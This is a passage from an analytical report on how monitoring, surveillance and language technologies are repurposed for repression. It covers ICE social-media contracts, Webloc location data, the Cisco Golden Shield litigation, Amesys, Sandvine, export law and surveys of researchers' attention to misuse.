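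Homeland Security denies trying to suppress speech or conducting mass surveillance. In statements that YAC News quotes, the department says its officers face coordinated campaigns of violence, and that death threats against them have risen by 8,000% since Trump returned to office. It refused to give the yearly numbers behind that percentage. An 8,000% increase could mean a rise from one threat to 81, or from 100 to 8,100. Threats against officers are a legitimate reason to monitor some posts, but without the numbers nobody outside the department can judge whether the threats justify monitoring on this scale.

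The civil rights lawyer Lauren Regan has defended people the authorities investigated for their online posts. According to YAC News, she told the Wall Street Journal that these clients had been rude about ICE but had made nothing close to a true threat. Her cases may not be typical, since she sees only people who come to her for help. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center similarly argues in EPIC's *Inside ICE’s plan to monitor ‘all social media activities’* that ICE appears to be using threats as an excuse to pursue people who say things it dislikes.

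ICE approved privacy rules for this monitoring in August 2025, a month before it hired Amivero. According to its privacy assessment, ICE will not directly notify people that it has captured their posts. People can avoid collection only by not posting or by limiting who can see their posts. The Office of Professional Responsibility may also run one-off searches on members of the public it is targeting.

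The assessment also says that every tool runs searches built on "threat-based keywords". This is hard to reconcile with the work statement from three months earlier. A search for threatening words would miss most criticism of ICE, such as a post saying that agents had lied to a neighbour, so it could not produce a reliable total of negative references. ICE may have dropped the total, its keywords may be broader than the term suggests, or the contractor may be doing something that the assessment doesn't describe. The published documents don't show which explanation is right, and anyone forecasting the contract's effects would need to know.

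The warning signs were unusually clear in this case. The 2025 request openly required vendors to count negative references, and bidders could have found nearly the same request from five years earlier. Sixteen companies still bid, compared with three in 2020. That increase is weak evidence that companies had become more willing, because ICE reserved the 2025 competition for small businesses and ran it under a different procedure.

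### Webloc and advertising data

A contractor that wants to locate the writer of a post can buy phone location data from the advertising industry. Many phone apps sell advertising space by auction. When the app loads, it sends bidders details about the phone, which can include its location and an advertising ID that lets advertisers recognise the phone later. Companies that receive these details can store and resell them. Even without the owner's name, the police can usually identify who owns a phone that is at one house most nights and at one office most weekdays.

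*Uncovering Webloc* (2026), from the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes Webloc as a surveillance system that uses data from apps and advertising to monitor hundreds of millions of people around the world. Advertisers use location data to show offers on phones that have been near a shoe shop. Police can use the same data to find phones that were near a demonstration, and then see where those phones were overnight.

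Webloc was built to watch people, so the repurposing happened earlier, when companies began selling advertising data for surveillance. The Israeli company Cobwebs Technologies developed Webloc before merging with Penlink, an American company that sells investigation software to police. ScheerPost's *Always Watching* (2025) reports that ICE has bought tools from Penlink that combine people's locations with their social media posts. According to Brewminate's *ICE Is Monitoring and Tracking Dissenters on Social Media*, the agency is paying Penlink millions of dollars under contracts whose stated purpose is investigating organised crime, trafficking and terrorism.

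Those are serious crimes, and location data can help to solve them. Brewminate objects that a recent presidential memorandum has widened the categories so far that they could include people who express views the administration dislikes. That would allow ICE to do more under the contracts without any change to their wording. However, there is no public record of ICE using Webloc to find a particular critic.

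Combining posts with location data matters because identifying writers is often harder than finding their posts. If an anonymous post shows a street corner at a certain time, checking which phones were there might narrow the writer down to a few people.

The closer a company was to the final buyer, the more clearly it could have foreseen this. The developer of a weather app sees only a payment from an advertising company and may never learn who else receives the data. A data broker knows its immediate customers. Penlink knows it sells to law enforcement, and warnings about both the data and the product were public. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2020 that American immigration agencies were buying phone locations gathered by ordinary apps. In December 2021, Meta removed about 200 accounts that it linked to Cobwebs and its customers. Meta said those customers often targeted activists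 and opposition politicians in Hong Kong and Mexico.

### What the buyers had in common

| Case | Original purpose | Buyer and terms | Use on public record | Clearest sign before the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geofeedia | Mapping public posts for newsrooms and marketers | Police forces, by subscription | Finding people with warrants in protest crowds | The company advertised the use |
| Hootsuite and Talkwalker | Managing accounts and measuring a brand's reputation | Homeland Security, through Seneca; up to about US$2.8 million by 2029. ICE also has a newer contract | Running official accounts | The dispute over ICE in 2020 |
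| Amivero order | Protecting ICE staff, partly with methods from brand monitoring | ICE; up to US$8.19 million over three years | Daily reports and files on people flagged by the office's contractors | ICE's published requests |
| Webloc | Surveillance, using location data that advertisers wanted for choosing whom to show advertisements | Penlink's customers include ICE, which pays it millions for several tools | Tracking phones; no public record of ICE using it on critics | Meta's findings about Cobwebs' customers |

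The clearest warnings about Geofeedia and the Amivero order came from the seller's or buyer's own words, and those about Hootsuite and Webloc came from earlier trouble over their customers. None came from the software itself. Studying only the software would have shown that Talkwalker sorts posts by sentiment, which it also does for furniture sellers. ICE's requests were much more informative because they listed addresses and Social Security numbers alongside the sentiment ratings.

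The cases also differ in how much a refusal could achieve. The platforms seriously damaged Geofeedia because they controlled the posts, and Geofeedia couldn't get the same feeds elsewhere. Hootsuite's withdrawal in 2020 affected ICE much less. The agency had already hired Barbaricum to monitor threats that spring, and by 2025 it could choose among sixteen bidders for the same service. A single vendor of sentiment analysis therefore adds little to what ICE can do, while a platform or a broker with unusual location data may add a lot. A vendor might still have good reasons to refuse, but its refusal is unlikely to stop the monitoring.

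### The products that nobody reports on

These four cases are known because something about them attracted journalists, campaigners or researchers. A tourist office could use social listening to count complaints about hotels for ten years without attracting that attention, and so could Hootsuite customers such as Adobe and Ikea when they measure their reputations. The cases therefore show that sellers of ordinary monitoring tools can end up supplying police and immigration agencies, but not how often the tools then serve repression.

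Suppose N monitoring products are on sale, a share r of them end up serving repression, and outsiders discover a share d of those. The expected number of known cases is then N × r × d. We would expect four known cases if there were 1,000 products, 0.8% were used for repression, and outsiders discovered half of those. We would also expect four if there were 100 products, 40% were used for repression, and outsiders discovered a tenth of those. All of these figures are invented except the four, and that count includes Hootsuite, although no one has shown that ICE used its software against critics. A developer would act very differently at a rate of 0.8% than at 40%, but cannot determine from the case reports which is closer to the true rate.

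The rate also depends on whether one counts customers or products. Geofeedia said it had more than 500 law enforcement and public safety customers. If it had exactly 500 and five of them had used it to watch protests, only 1% of those customers would have misused the product, but the product would still count as repurposed. A company deciding whether to release a tool might care about the share of products that are repurposed, while one deciding whether to accept a particular police force as a customer needs something closer to the share of customers that misuse the product.

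Some sales are also easier to discover than others. American agencies publish contract values, and the ACLU could use records laws to obtain a company's emails to the police. A vendor selling to a government without such laws leaves much less evidence, although critics may be in greater danger there. Journalists have also paid close attention to ICE since 2025, so they are more likely to report on its contracts than on those of a little-known county police force. The known cases probably make American immigration enforcement look more important, relative to the rest of the world, than it is.

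Nobody has counted how often these warning signs came before harmless sales, and the predictors of function creep have the same weakness. Employees at many companies have objected to government contracts, and many agencies ask for sentiment ratings to find out whether the public likes them. ICE's request for the home addresses of people who post threats is probably a stronger sign than its request for sentiment ratings, since fewer harmless customers would ask for addresses, but this is only a judgement.

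A better study would start from contracts instead of scandals. Researchers could take every social listening contract that American public bodies signed in a given year, record the signs of possible repressive use visible at the time, and then follow each contract for perhaps five years through records requests and interviews. Databases like HigherGov already supply much of the list. The study would still miss uses that agencies conceal and tools they get without a contract, such as a free complaint classifier that a ministry downloads.

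## What sellers knew, from court records and leaked files

Contracts show what a buyer asked for, but seldom what the seller expected to happen next. Sales presentations, internal reports and system plans written before or during the sale are better evidence of the seller's expectations, because their writers didn't yet know how the sale would turn out. These documents mostly become public through lawsuits and leaks, so the public ones overrepresent sales that went badly.

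A seller can have one of three levels of knowledge about repressive use. Some sellers designed or adapted a product for repression. Some sold an ordinary product after being told, by the buyer or someone else, that the buyer was using it for repression or planned to. Others had only general warning signs, such as a customer's human rights record. Forecasting matters most to this last group, since a company that designs a tool for repression already knows how it is meant to be used.

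### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Cisco Systems, a Californian company, makes routers and switches, which direct internet traffic. In the early 2000s it won orders to supply the Golden Shield, a Chinese project to digitise the police and monitor the internet. The Chinese authorities had banned Falun Gong, a religious movement, in 1999 and were detaining and torturing its followers. In 2011 members of the movement sued Cisco and two of its executives, alleging that the company had helped the police find them.

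*Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (Berzon and Christen, 2023) sets out the allegations in detail. The appeal judges had to accept them as true because a lower court had dismissed the case before anyone tested the evidence. The table compares the alleged features with their ordinary counterparts.

| What Cisco allegedly supplied | Ordinary counterpart | Alleged adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| A library of "signatures" with regular updates | An antivirus program's list of known viruses | Patterns of internet use typical of Falun Gong members |
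| An email tool from Ironport | A spam filter | Recognising pictures that believers forwarded to each other |
| National police databases | Criminal case files | "Lifetime" profiles covering relatives, contacts and past interrogations |
| A network of video cameras | City cameras for traffic and crime | Identifying believers at protests and religious gatherings |
| Training for security officers | Customer training | Teaching officers to use the tools to suppress Falun Gong |

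Cisco denies adapting its products. Its general counsel, Mark Chandler, gave the fullest version of its defence to a Senate subcommittee in May 2008. Chandler (2008) said that Cisco sold the same equipment everywhere and that the technology that stops viruses also filters websites. An administrator who knows that a site spreads spyware can block its numerical address, and a censor can block a dissident's site in the same way. Chandler added that at least a dozen other companies sold similar technology, and that no one could feasibly build network equipment without it.

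This argument, that the two tasks are the same, is persuasive for routers but doesn't answer the allegation about signatures. A program that compares traffic with a list is neutral in roughly the same way as a model that reads written policies, because the list determines the target. If the Chinese police wrote the list, they repurposed an ordinary product that Cisco sold them. The lawsuit claims that Cisco's engineers wrote the list and kept it up to date, which would mean they did the repurposing themselves, but no court has decided who wrote it.

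### The presentations

The best-known document is an internal Cisco presentation from 2002, about 90 pages long, which leaked in 2008. According to Nextgov's *Cisco grilled for allegedly helping Chinese surveillance* (2008), it outlined Chinese law enforcement objectives, including combating Falun Gong. Chandler told the senators that these were not Cisco's views and that the document did not propose adopting the government's goals. The Taipei Times (2011) reported that Cisco also blamed a low-level employee for the leaked material. In their lawsuit, the plaintiffs cite another marketing slide, on which the Golden Shield's stated goals were to "douzheng evil Falun Gong cult and other hostile elements". They translate *douzheng* as "violent struggle", and say Cisco knew that the Communist Party used the term for campaigns of persecution.

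Journalists at the Associated Press (AP) read another presentation, from 2008, which stated that Cisco's products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web (Kang, 2025, *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*). This evidence is firmer than the lawsuit's because it doesn't depend on the plaintiffs' description. The figure is a sales claim about recall, and doesn't measure how many other pages the products would have flagged by mistake. But measuring recall honestly would have required a collection of Falun Gong pages to test the products on, which a company selling only generic filters would have had no reason to assemble. *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco’s technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026) reports that other presentations the AP reviewed treated Falun Gong material as a "threat".

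A manager in 2002 might have skimmed past the page of a 90-page presentation that readers today know to look for. The lawsuit lists other warnings that would have been harder to miss. Shareholders put forward resolutions about human rights abuses in seven different years between 2002 and 2010. Consultants hired by Cisco allegedly sent it regular summaries of news about the Golden Shield that made the use of torture clear. The US State Department had reported on the detention and torture of Falun Gong members every year since 1999.

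In Cisco's defence, Chandler said that the 2002 presentation described the Chinese government's aims and not the company's. That accepts that at least one employee had written those aims down, so even on Cisco's own account, people inside the company knew that the police wanted to combat Falun Gong. Whether senior managers understood this and whether engineers acted on it remain in dispute.

### A ruling that left the facts untested

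The appeals court had to decide how much a seller must know before it shares responsibility for a customer's crimes. Some American courts require that the seller wanted to help with the crime. This court instead required knowledge, which includes awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that the seller's acts would assist a crime. Judge Berzon's majority opinion drew on trials after the Second World War. A British tribunal convicted the owner of a chemical company and an assistant for supplying the SS with poison gas that they knew would be used to kill people, even though the product was a delousing agent with lawful uses. Another tribunal acquitted defendants over sales of poison gas because the evidence did not show that they knew of its criminal purpose.

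Cisco argued that the Chinese police could have used its tools lawfully. The court agreed that the police had used them for some ordinary police work, but said this did not make the alleged help with persecution any less substantial. It took the same view of a guesthouse that was used for both peace negotiations and arms transfers in a more recent war crimes case. Under this approach, a product's harmless uses don't protect a seller who knows about a harmful one. In July 2023 the court allowed the main claims to go ahead. Judge Christen disagreed in part, because a verdict against Cisco would require an American court to find that Chinese authorities had broken international law.

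The US Supreme Court reversed the decision on 23 June 2026. The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets American courts hear foreigners' claims about violations of international law. In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), six of the nine justices held that courts may not create new kinds of claims under this law, because that power belongs to Congress. The law now allows at most claims for piracy, attacks on an ambassador's rights or breaches of safe conduct. Eight justices agreed that a separate 1991 law on torture covers people who subject someone to torture but not those who help them.

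Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that Cisco had not disputed that international law recognises liability for aiding such abuses. The majority did not say whether Cisco had helped the police find anyone. On foreseeability, the case therefore provides detailed allegations, some genuine documents and a denial, but no judge or jury ever weighed them.

Three weeks after the Cisco ruling, CACI (2026), a military contractor, argued that the ruling should also overturn a jury's verdict against the company over the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Scheffer (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, expects that victims may still be able to sue in state and foreign courts. Scheffer, a former US ambassador for war crimes issues, joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. The threat of a lawsuit was already fairly weak. Scheffer counts 52 successes among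 about 300 suits brought under the 1789 law by 2022. According to the majority opinion, however, many more plaintiffs had obtained large settlements, which sellers now also have less reason to fear.

### American technology and the Chinese police

The AP's investigation, published in September 2025, drew on tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, and on classified government plans that a whistleblower took out of China. Its reporters also read thousands of procurement records and interviewed more than 100 people. They checked the Landasoft files by looking up phone numbers and comparing the contents with public records, according to The Independent.

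Kang describes the Yangs, a family of farmers in Jiangsu province who filed complaints after local authorities ordered them off their land in 2009. The government now receives records of their train tickets, hotel bookings, messages and calls. More than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried about 20 times in recent years to take their grievance to Beijing, and masked men have stopped them, often before they could leave. As with the bank customers in Henan, officials already knew who the Yangs were, so software for finding complaints would have added little.

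Plans from 2009 show that IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on a later phase of the Golden Shield. One of Huadi's plans stated the aim to "consolidate Communist Party rule", but Kang's account doesn't establish that anyone at IBM read that line. IBM's own pamphlet of August 2009 mentioned the riots in Xinjiang a month earlier and offered technology to "ensure urban safety and stability". Hundreds of people had died in those riots, so a company could make that offer without expecting the police to persecute peaceful people.

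Other sales material is harder to excuse. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance company used Dell's official WeChat account to promote a laptop with "all-race recognition". Mass detentions of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang, were well under way by then. The hard drive maker Seagate wrote in 2022 that it had "tailor made" drives for video systems that help police "control key persons". "Key persons" is a police term for people on blacklists. Seagate, like Geofeedia, advertised this use, which nobody could have predicted by examining a hard drive.

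IBM called its past dealings with the Chinese government "old, stale interactions" and said it had not contemplated misuse at the time. It also said it had banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015 and suspended its business with Huadi in 2019. Most of the companies that replied said they had complied with export law. They may well have, because the American ban on selling police equipment to China dates from the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and doesn't account for newer technology or general-purpose products. Raj Bhala, a trade law expert at the University of Kansas, said the AP's findings fall in "the kind of gray area that we put in exams".

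The sellers and their critics also disagree about whether the sales made a difference. Valentin Weber, who has studied the Chinese police's use of American technology, told the AP that China's own capability was "close to zero". The plaintiffs in the Cisco case say the same about the early 2000s. Chandler told senators that Chinese firms were among the many suppliers of similar technology. These claims could all be true if American companies together gave the police something they couldn't have built, but any one company could have been replaced by another. Each company would then be right that refusing alone would change little. Since 2019, Chinese companies have replaced some of the American products, so the same sales would probably add less today.

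### Amesys in Libya

The French company Amesys sold Eagle, a system for intercepting and searching internet traffic, to Muammar Gaddafi's government under a 2007 contract. In August 2011, as the government fell, Wall Street Journal reporters found an abandoned monitoring centre in Tripoli with training manuals that bore the company's name. The International Federation for Human Rights and France's Human Rights League filed a criminal complaint in Paris that October.

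Amesys replied that it had signed the contract while Western governments were rebuilding relations with Libya. It said the aim was to fight terrorism and crime, and that the equipment covered only a few thousand internet connections. Gaddafi had given up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2007 European leaders were doing business with him too. A seller could reasonably have thought Libya was improving.

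This defence is less convincing given who the customer was. French journalists reported that Amesys dealt with Abdullah al-Senussi, Gaddafi's intelligence chief. A Paris court had convicted Senussi in his absence in 1999 over the bombing of a French airliner that killed 170 people. Amesys could have seen a risk in giving his service a system for reading emails without predicting that its use would expand. In December 2011 the French news site OWNI reported that screenshots in an Eagle manual contained the names or addresses of Libyan opposition figures, some of them living in Britain. If the report is right, whoever prepared the manual had seen some of the people the Libyans were watching.

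Libyans who joined the case told French judges that security agents had arrested and tortured them after intercepting their messages. In 2021 investigating judges placed Amesys and former executives under formal investigation for complicity in torture. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld this in November 2022 for the company and its executives, but not for two employees. A formal investigation in France requires serious or consistent evidence against the suspect, so it is more than an accusation but much less than a conviction. As of November 2022, eleven years after the complaint, nobody had stood trial.

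Eagle was a surveillance product from the start, so Amesys only had to predict who would be watched. The case is useful for judging how much a developer can learn from a buyer's identity, but it is a poor guide to ordinary products such as customer-service software.

### Sandvine and the cost of staying

Sandvine, a network company founded in Canada, is a closer parallel to ordinary AI. It made equipment for deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of passing internet traffic as well as its destination. An internet provider can use this equipment to keep video calls smooth on a busy network or to stop malicious software, and a government can use it to block a newspaper.

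In March 2018 the Citizen Lab reported finding Sandvine devices on networks in Turkey and Egypt. In Turkey, someone was using them to redirect people who tried to download ordinary programs to versions containing spyware. The devices were also blocking political and news websites in both countries. Sandvine rejected the report as inaccurate and misleading, so it knew about the allegations by then, whether or not it believed them.

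During Belarus's disputed presidential election in August 2020, the authorities cut off much of the internet. Bloomberg News reported that Sandvine's equipment had helped them do it, and that an executive had told staff the company did not want to be the world's police. After public criticism, Sandvine cancelled the deal in September. It said that someone had inserted custom code into its products to restrict information during the election. If so, the buyer had adapted an ordinary product after delivery, and Sandvine could not have found the code by inspecting its equipment before the sale. But Belarus already had a long record of blocking websites, and two years earlier the company had received a detailed report about similar uses elsewhere.

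Sandvine kept its business in Egypt. In September 2023 the Citizen Lab linked Sandvine's equipment to an attempt to put spyware on the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian politician who planned to run for president. In February 2024 the US Commerce Department put Sandvine on its Entity List, which restricts companies' access to American technology. The department said Egypt's government had used the company's products for mass web monitoring and censorship.

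Sandvine changed its policy within months of the listing, which restricted its supplies. In September 2024 it announced that it had left 32 countries, was leaving another 24, and would concentrate on customers in democracies. The department removed it from the list in October. Before the listing, six years of published evidence had led to one cancelled contract. The listing may not be the only reason for the change, since the company was also under financial pressure and changing its leadership. Still, the timing suggests that Sandvine already had the information it needed to predict misuse but lacked a sufficient reason to act on it. Hootsuite was in a similar position when it returned to working with immigration enforcement after its employees had objected.

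### Which sellers knew what

The table gives each seller a grade twice, because the documented facts and the accusations often support different ones.

| Seller | Grade on the firmest evidence | Grade if the other claims are true | What a court or government decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Told: an employee recorded the aim of combating Falun Gong | Designed for repression | Nothing about the facts |
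| IBM | General warning signs | Told, if its staff read Huadi's plans | Nothing |
| Dell (the 2019 laptop) | Designed or adapted to recognise ethnicity, by its own advertising | The same | Nothing |
| Seagate | Told: it named the police use in its own marketing | Designed for it, if "tailor made" was literally true | Nothing about these sales |
| Amesys | General warning signs, but very strong ones | Told | A French appeal court upheld the formal investigation |
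| Sandvine in Belarus, before the election | General warning signs | The same | Nothing |
| Sandvine in Egypt, after March 2018 | Told | The same | The US government restricted its supplies, then lifted the restriction |

Several of these grades are debatable. Dell's advertisement shows what Dell claimed the laptop could do and whom it hoped to sell it to, but doesn't show that police used one to pick out Uyghurs. "Told" also covers a wide range, from a line in a junior employee's presentation to a public report naming the company.

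The documents suggest that in most of these sales, someone at the company had specific information about the repressive use before the relationship ended, often because a customer or salesperson had written it down. Only one row in the table rests on an official finding that the seller's product was used for repression, and a government department made that finding without a trial. Counting only proven cases would therefore miss nearly all of the sellers who knew, while counting every accusation would make every seller look complicit.

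That doesn't apply to every developer, because the companies in the table all had customers to talk to. Nvidia and Intel, whose chips went into Chinese camera systems, knew they were working with surveillance companies, but the maker of a chip sold through several distributors might know nothing. The researchers behind the 2019 complaint data had no customers.

The records are also biased toward sellers whose staff wrote incriminating things down, which companies have since had good reason to stop doing. A seller can avoid learning more than general warning signs by never asking customers what the product is for. How well the law deals with this depends on whether the legal test is what a seller knew or what it should have found out.

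### What the law asks sellers to foresee

Three sets of rules use different tests.

| | EU AI Act | EU dual-use regulation | UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key wording | Misuse "which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems" | The exporter "is aware, according to its due diligence findings", that the items are intended for repression | Harm "directly linked to their operations, products or services by their business relationships" |
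| Threshold | What a provider could reasonably expect, whether or not it did | Actual awareness of the intended use | Actual and potential harm, with no need to know of a particular plan |
| What the company must do | Assess the risk and reduce it | Notify the authorities, who decide whether it needs a licence | Investigate, act on the findings, track the results and report them |
| Main gap | The duty covers only "high-risk" systems | It covers only products designed for covert surveillance | No penalty |
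| Status | Law since 2024. The high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay to as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing | In force since September 2021 | Endorsed by the UN Human Rights Council in 2011, and not binding |

The AI Act's wording sounds closest to a duty to predict repurposing. It starts from a system's intended purpose, somewhat as purpose limitation does for personal data, and requires providers to consider departures from it. But the idea comes from product safety law, which typically deals with people who ignore a machine's instructions. It is unclear how far "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" covers a government that deliberately turns a tool against its critics. A complaint detector for airlines would also normally fall outside the high-risk categories. The Act exempts systems used exclusively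 for national security, and it governs the European market, so a company that sells only to a ministry outside Europe may have no obligations under it to that country's citizens.

Article 5 of the dual-use regulation lets an authority demand an export licence by informing the exporter that a product is or "may be" intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The exporter has to notify the authority only if it knows of the intended use, though the reference to due diligence implies that it should look. Member states may extend the duty to notify to exporters with grounds for suspicion. Tying the duty to knowledge gives careless companies some advantage, because a company that looks carefully is more likely to find something it must report. The Ninth Circuit's approach in the Cisco case would have reduced that advantage, because a court could infer knowledge from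 widely reported abuses.

A more basic limit is that Article 5 covers only products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". Eagle would probably qualify today, but ordinary social listening software would not, however clearly the customer described its plans. Adapting such software for a secret police force could bring it under the rule, so customisation matters as much here as it did in the Cisco lawsuit.

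The Guiding Principles have no such limit. Under them, companies should keep checking as circumstances change, which suits products whose uses expand over time, and should use whatever influence they have over a customer who causes harm. If that fails, companies should consider ending the relationship. Sandvine's withdrawal in 2024 was roughly what the principles recommend, but it came six years late. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024 will make part of this compulsory for very large companies, but it doesn't yet apply. Its duties on the sales side cover the distribution, transport and storage of a product, but not what customers do with it.

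Suppose a European company sells ordinary complaint-detection software to an interior ministry outside the EU, and an official mentions in a sales call that the ministry wants the names of people who insult the minister. The AI Act would probably not apply, because the sale is abroad and the product isn't high-risk. Article 5 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation would not require the company to notify anyone, because the software wasn't designed for covert surveillance. A member state could have used a separate power to restrict such exports on human rights grounds. Under the UN Guiding Principles, the company should act on what it heard, but it would face no penalty if it didn't.

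## What researchers say and write about misuse of their work

Researchers who put a model or dataset online have no customer to alert them to a repressive use, so they have to think of it themselves or hear about it from a colleague or reviewer. Surveys, interviews and studies of published papers give some idea of how often either happens.

### Two surveys of language researchers

Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and three colleagues ran the survey for *Thorny Roses* from April to June 2022. It closed five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answers reflect what specialists thought when far fewer people could use a language model. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed the survey. Most worked in universities, and nearly all in Europe or North America.

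The respondents listed 180 tasks they worked on, and Kaffee and colleagues asked how someone could misuse each one and how vulnerable it was. Besides surveillance and the oppression of social groups, respondents often named disinformation, and some named censorship. One respondent tested projects by asking, "How could a corporation or government use this to surveil people?" About 77% considered misuse important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Kaffee and colleagues report that a majority worried about misuse of their own work, but don't give the exact share.

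On a vulnerability scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant very vulnerable, respondents rated information extraction 2.8 on average and text mining 2.7. These were the lowest averages among the 11 areas with at least three answers, even though respondents named surveillance as a harm for both. Complaint detection is closely related to these areas. Some researchers could apparently name a task's repressive use and still think the task fairly safe, although with so few answers per area, the ranking could easily have been different.

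About 32% of the researchers surveyed said they did nothing to limit misuse of their work. Another 23% chose tasks they thought were hard to misuse, such as niche problems that "(hopefully) can't be generalised". Others wrote ethics statements or restricted access to their data and code. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support.

People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish a survey about it, so these answers may overstate concern in the field. Not all respondents were sympathetic, and one commented, "Please don't ruin science." *Thorny Roses* cites a broader 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues, in which 59% of language researchers agreed that it is unethical to build systems that can easily be misused.

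van Miltenburg (2025), in *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, reports on a later survey of researchers who work on programs that write text. In October 2024 van Miltenburg sent it to a mailing list of 400 to 500 people, and 23 replied. They named disinformation, impersonation, scams, lost creative work and the energy that models consume, among other harms. Surveillance, censorship and the punishment of dissent do not appear in the report's list. The closest entry is "military applications", which came up as an example of research that might be out of bounds.

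This may be because text generators produce text, and surveillance mostly requires software that reads it. Respondents in 2022 did not name surveillance among the harms of text generation either. But a general language model can both read and write, so a ministry can use the same model to sort its critics' posts and write press releases. Researchers who consider only the task they specialise in will miss this. The evidence is thin, since about 95% of the list didn't reply and van Miltenburg grouped the answers without counting them.

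Two of the 23 objected to the survey itself. One called it "a ridiculous question" and compared text generation to matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink. Such a broad question doesn't single out any tool, just as a theory that predicts function creep everywhere doesn't. A more specific question might, such as whether a police force that already has other tools would pay for this one.

### Statements that a conference required

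In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its possible good and bad effects on society. The resulting sample was much larger than any survey's and didn't depend on volunteers. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collects the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, which the conference allowed for theoretical work. The statements averaged 169 words. The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and discussed possible misuse in detail.

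The word "privacy" appeared 403 times in these statements, "malicious" 113 times and "surveillance" 79 times, so at most 4% of the papers used the word "surveillance". Authors could have described spying in other words, and many NeurIPS papers are about mathematics with no obvious connection to it. Still, 96 of the papers were primarily about computer vision, and their statements were shorter on average than those of papers on language.

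Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. They found that 58 discussed privacy, which covered both surveillance and methods for protecting personal data. Misuse by malicious actors came up repeatedly, but they didn't count the statements that raised it. So neither study gives the share of authors who named a harmful use, let alone a repressive one.

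The warnings that authors did write varied in how specific they were. One team ended an otherwise positive statement by noting that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities", which gives a reader no reason to worry about that paper more than others. Another team had made neural networks more efficient on small devices, and warned that this could worsen "heavy surveillance". This is a better prediction because the team explained how their work would help, though they didn't name a likely user. About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, often only by naming a field such as healthcare. About 10% mentioned timing, usually just to separate immediate effects from later ones.

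Some authors denied that their paper made a difference to misuse. One team wrote that its method "does not introduce a radical new capability" and was therefore unlikely to help anyone misuse machine learning. This may well be right for a single paper, but small improvements can add up, as the sales to the Golden Shield may have.

It is hard to tell from these statements what their authors foresaw, because someone who wrote a bland one may have seen no danger, been in a hurry, or seen a danger and left it out. Authors were writing for the reviewers who would decide on their papers, and had little to gain by describing a harmful use. The conference said it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but it also said it might reject papers on ethical grounds. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement.

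In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors record whether their paper discusses negative effects, and they can answer no. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers no and adds, "We did not address any negative societal impacts." That may be reasonable for its subject, but the answer doesn't show what the authors considered. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises the checklist for making ethics look like bureaucracy and for failing to reach the papers' readers.

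### Why researchers don't look ahead

In *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023), 20 computer scientists at ten North American institutions described how they thought about the unintended consequences of their work. These include misuse but also accidents, such as a system that unintentionally offends its users. All 20 said that researchers should consider such consequences, but none did so until they were required to or something went wrong. Eighteen had already seen their own work have unintended consequences.

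The researchers blamed the pressure to publish quickly and the lack of an accepted method. None used the existing card sets and similar tools for imagining a technology's effects. Several relied on their university's ethics board to catch problems, but these boards protect study participants, and American rules bar them from reviewing effects on society at large. Doctoral students expected their advisers to notice dangers, while some professors assumed students had learned to do this in ethics courses. Others thought their good intentions made harm unlikely, or that a prototype was too obscure to misuse.

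One doctoral student had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. Do and colleagues write that the student neither anticipated this nor reacted to it, but the student also said "that is kind of why they were funding us". It is unclear from the interview whether the student understood the funder's purpose during the project, so the case could be evidence of a failure of foresight or of continuing the work despite foreseeing its use.

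Some foresight also never appears in published papers. Three of the interviewees had ended a project or dropped an idea because of its consequences, and an adviser had turned down one student's proposal because it might have harmful uses. Abandoned projects don't produce papers, so nobody reading NeurIPS statements would know about them. Two other researchers discovered problems after publication but couldn't revise the paper without retracting it or adding substantial new results.

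In *Abstracted Away* (2026), a group of early-career researchers write that discussions around them still emphasised the benefits of computer vision after reports of its destructive uses had become widespread. They also felt pressure to gain credibility by working on topics that left ethics aside. This is one account, from people unusually troubled by the issue, but it suggests that some researchers have professional reasons to keep such worries to themselves.

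### When a reviewer raises the problem

Once a reviewer has warned authors about a concern, they can no longer be unaware of it. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied what authors do after such warnings. Reviewers for ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, can flag a paper for ethical review, and the conference publishes the reviews even of papers it rejects. The researchers found 446 flagged papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later appeared elsewhere, and compared the two versions of each.

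| Change related to the reviewer's concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17% |

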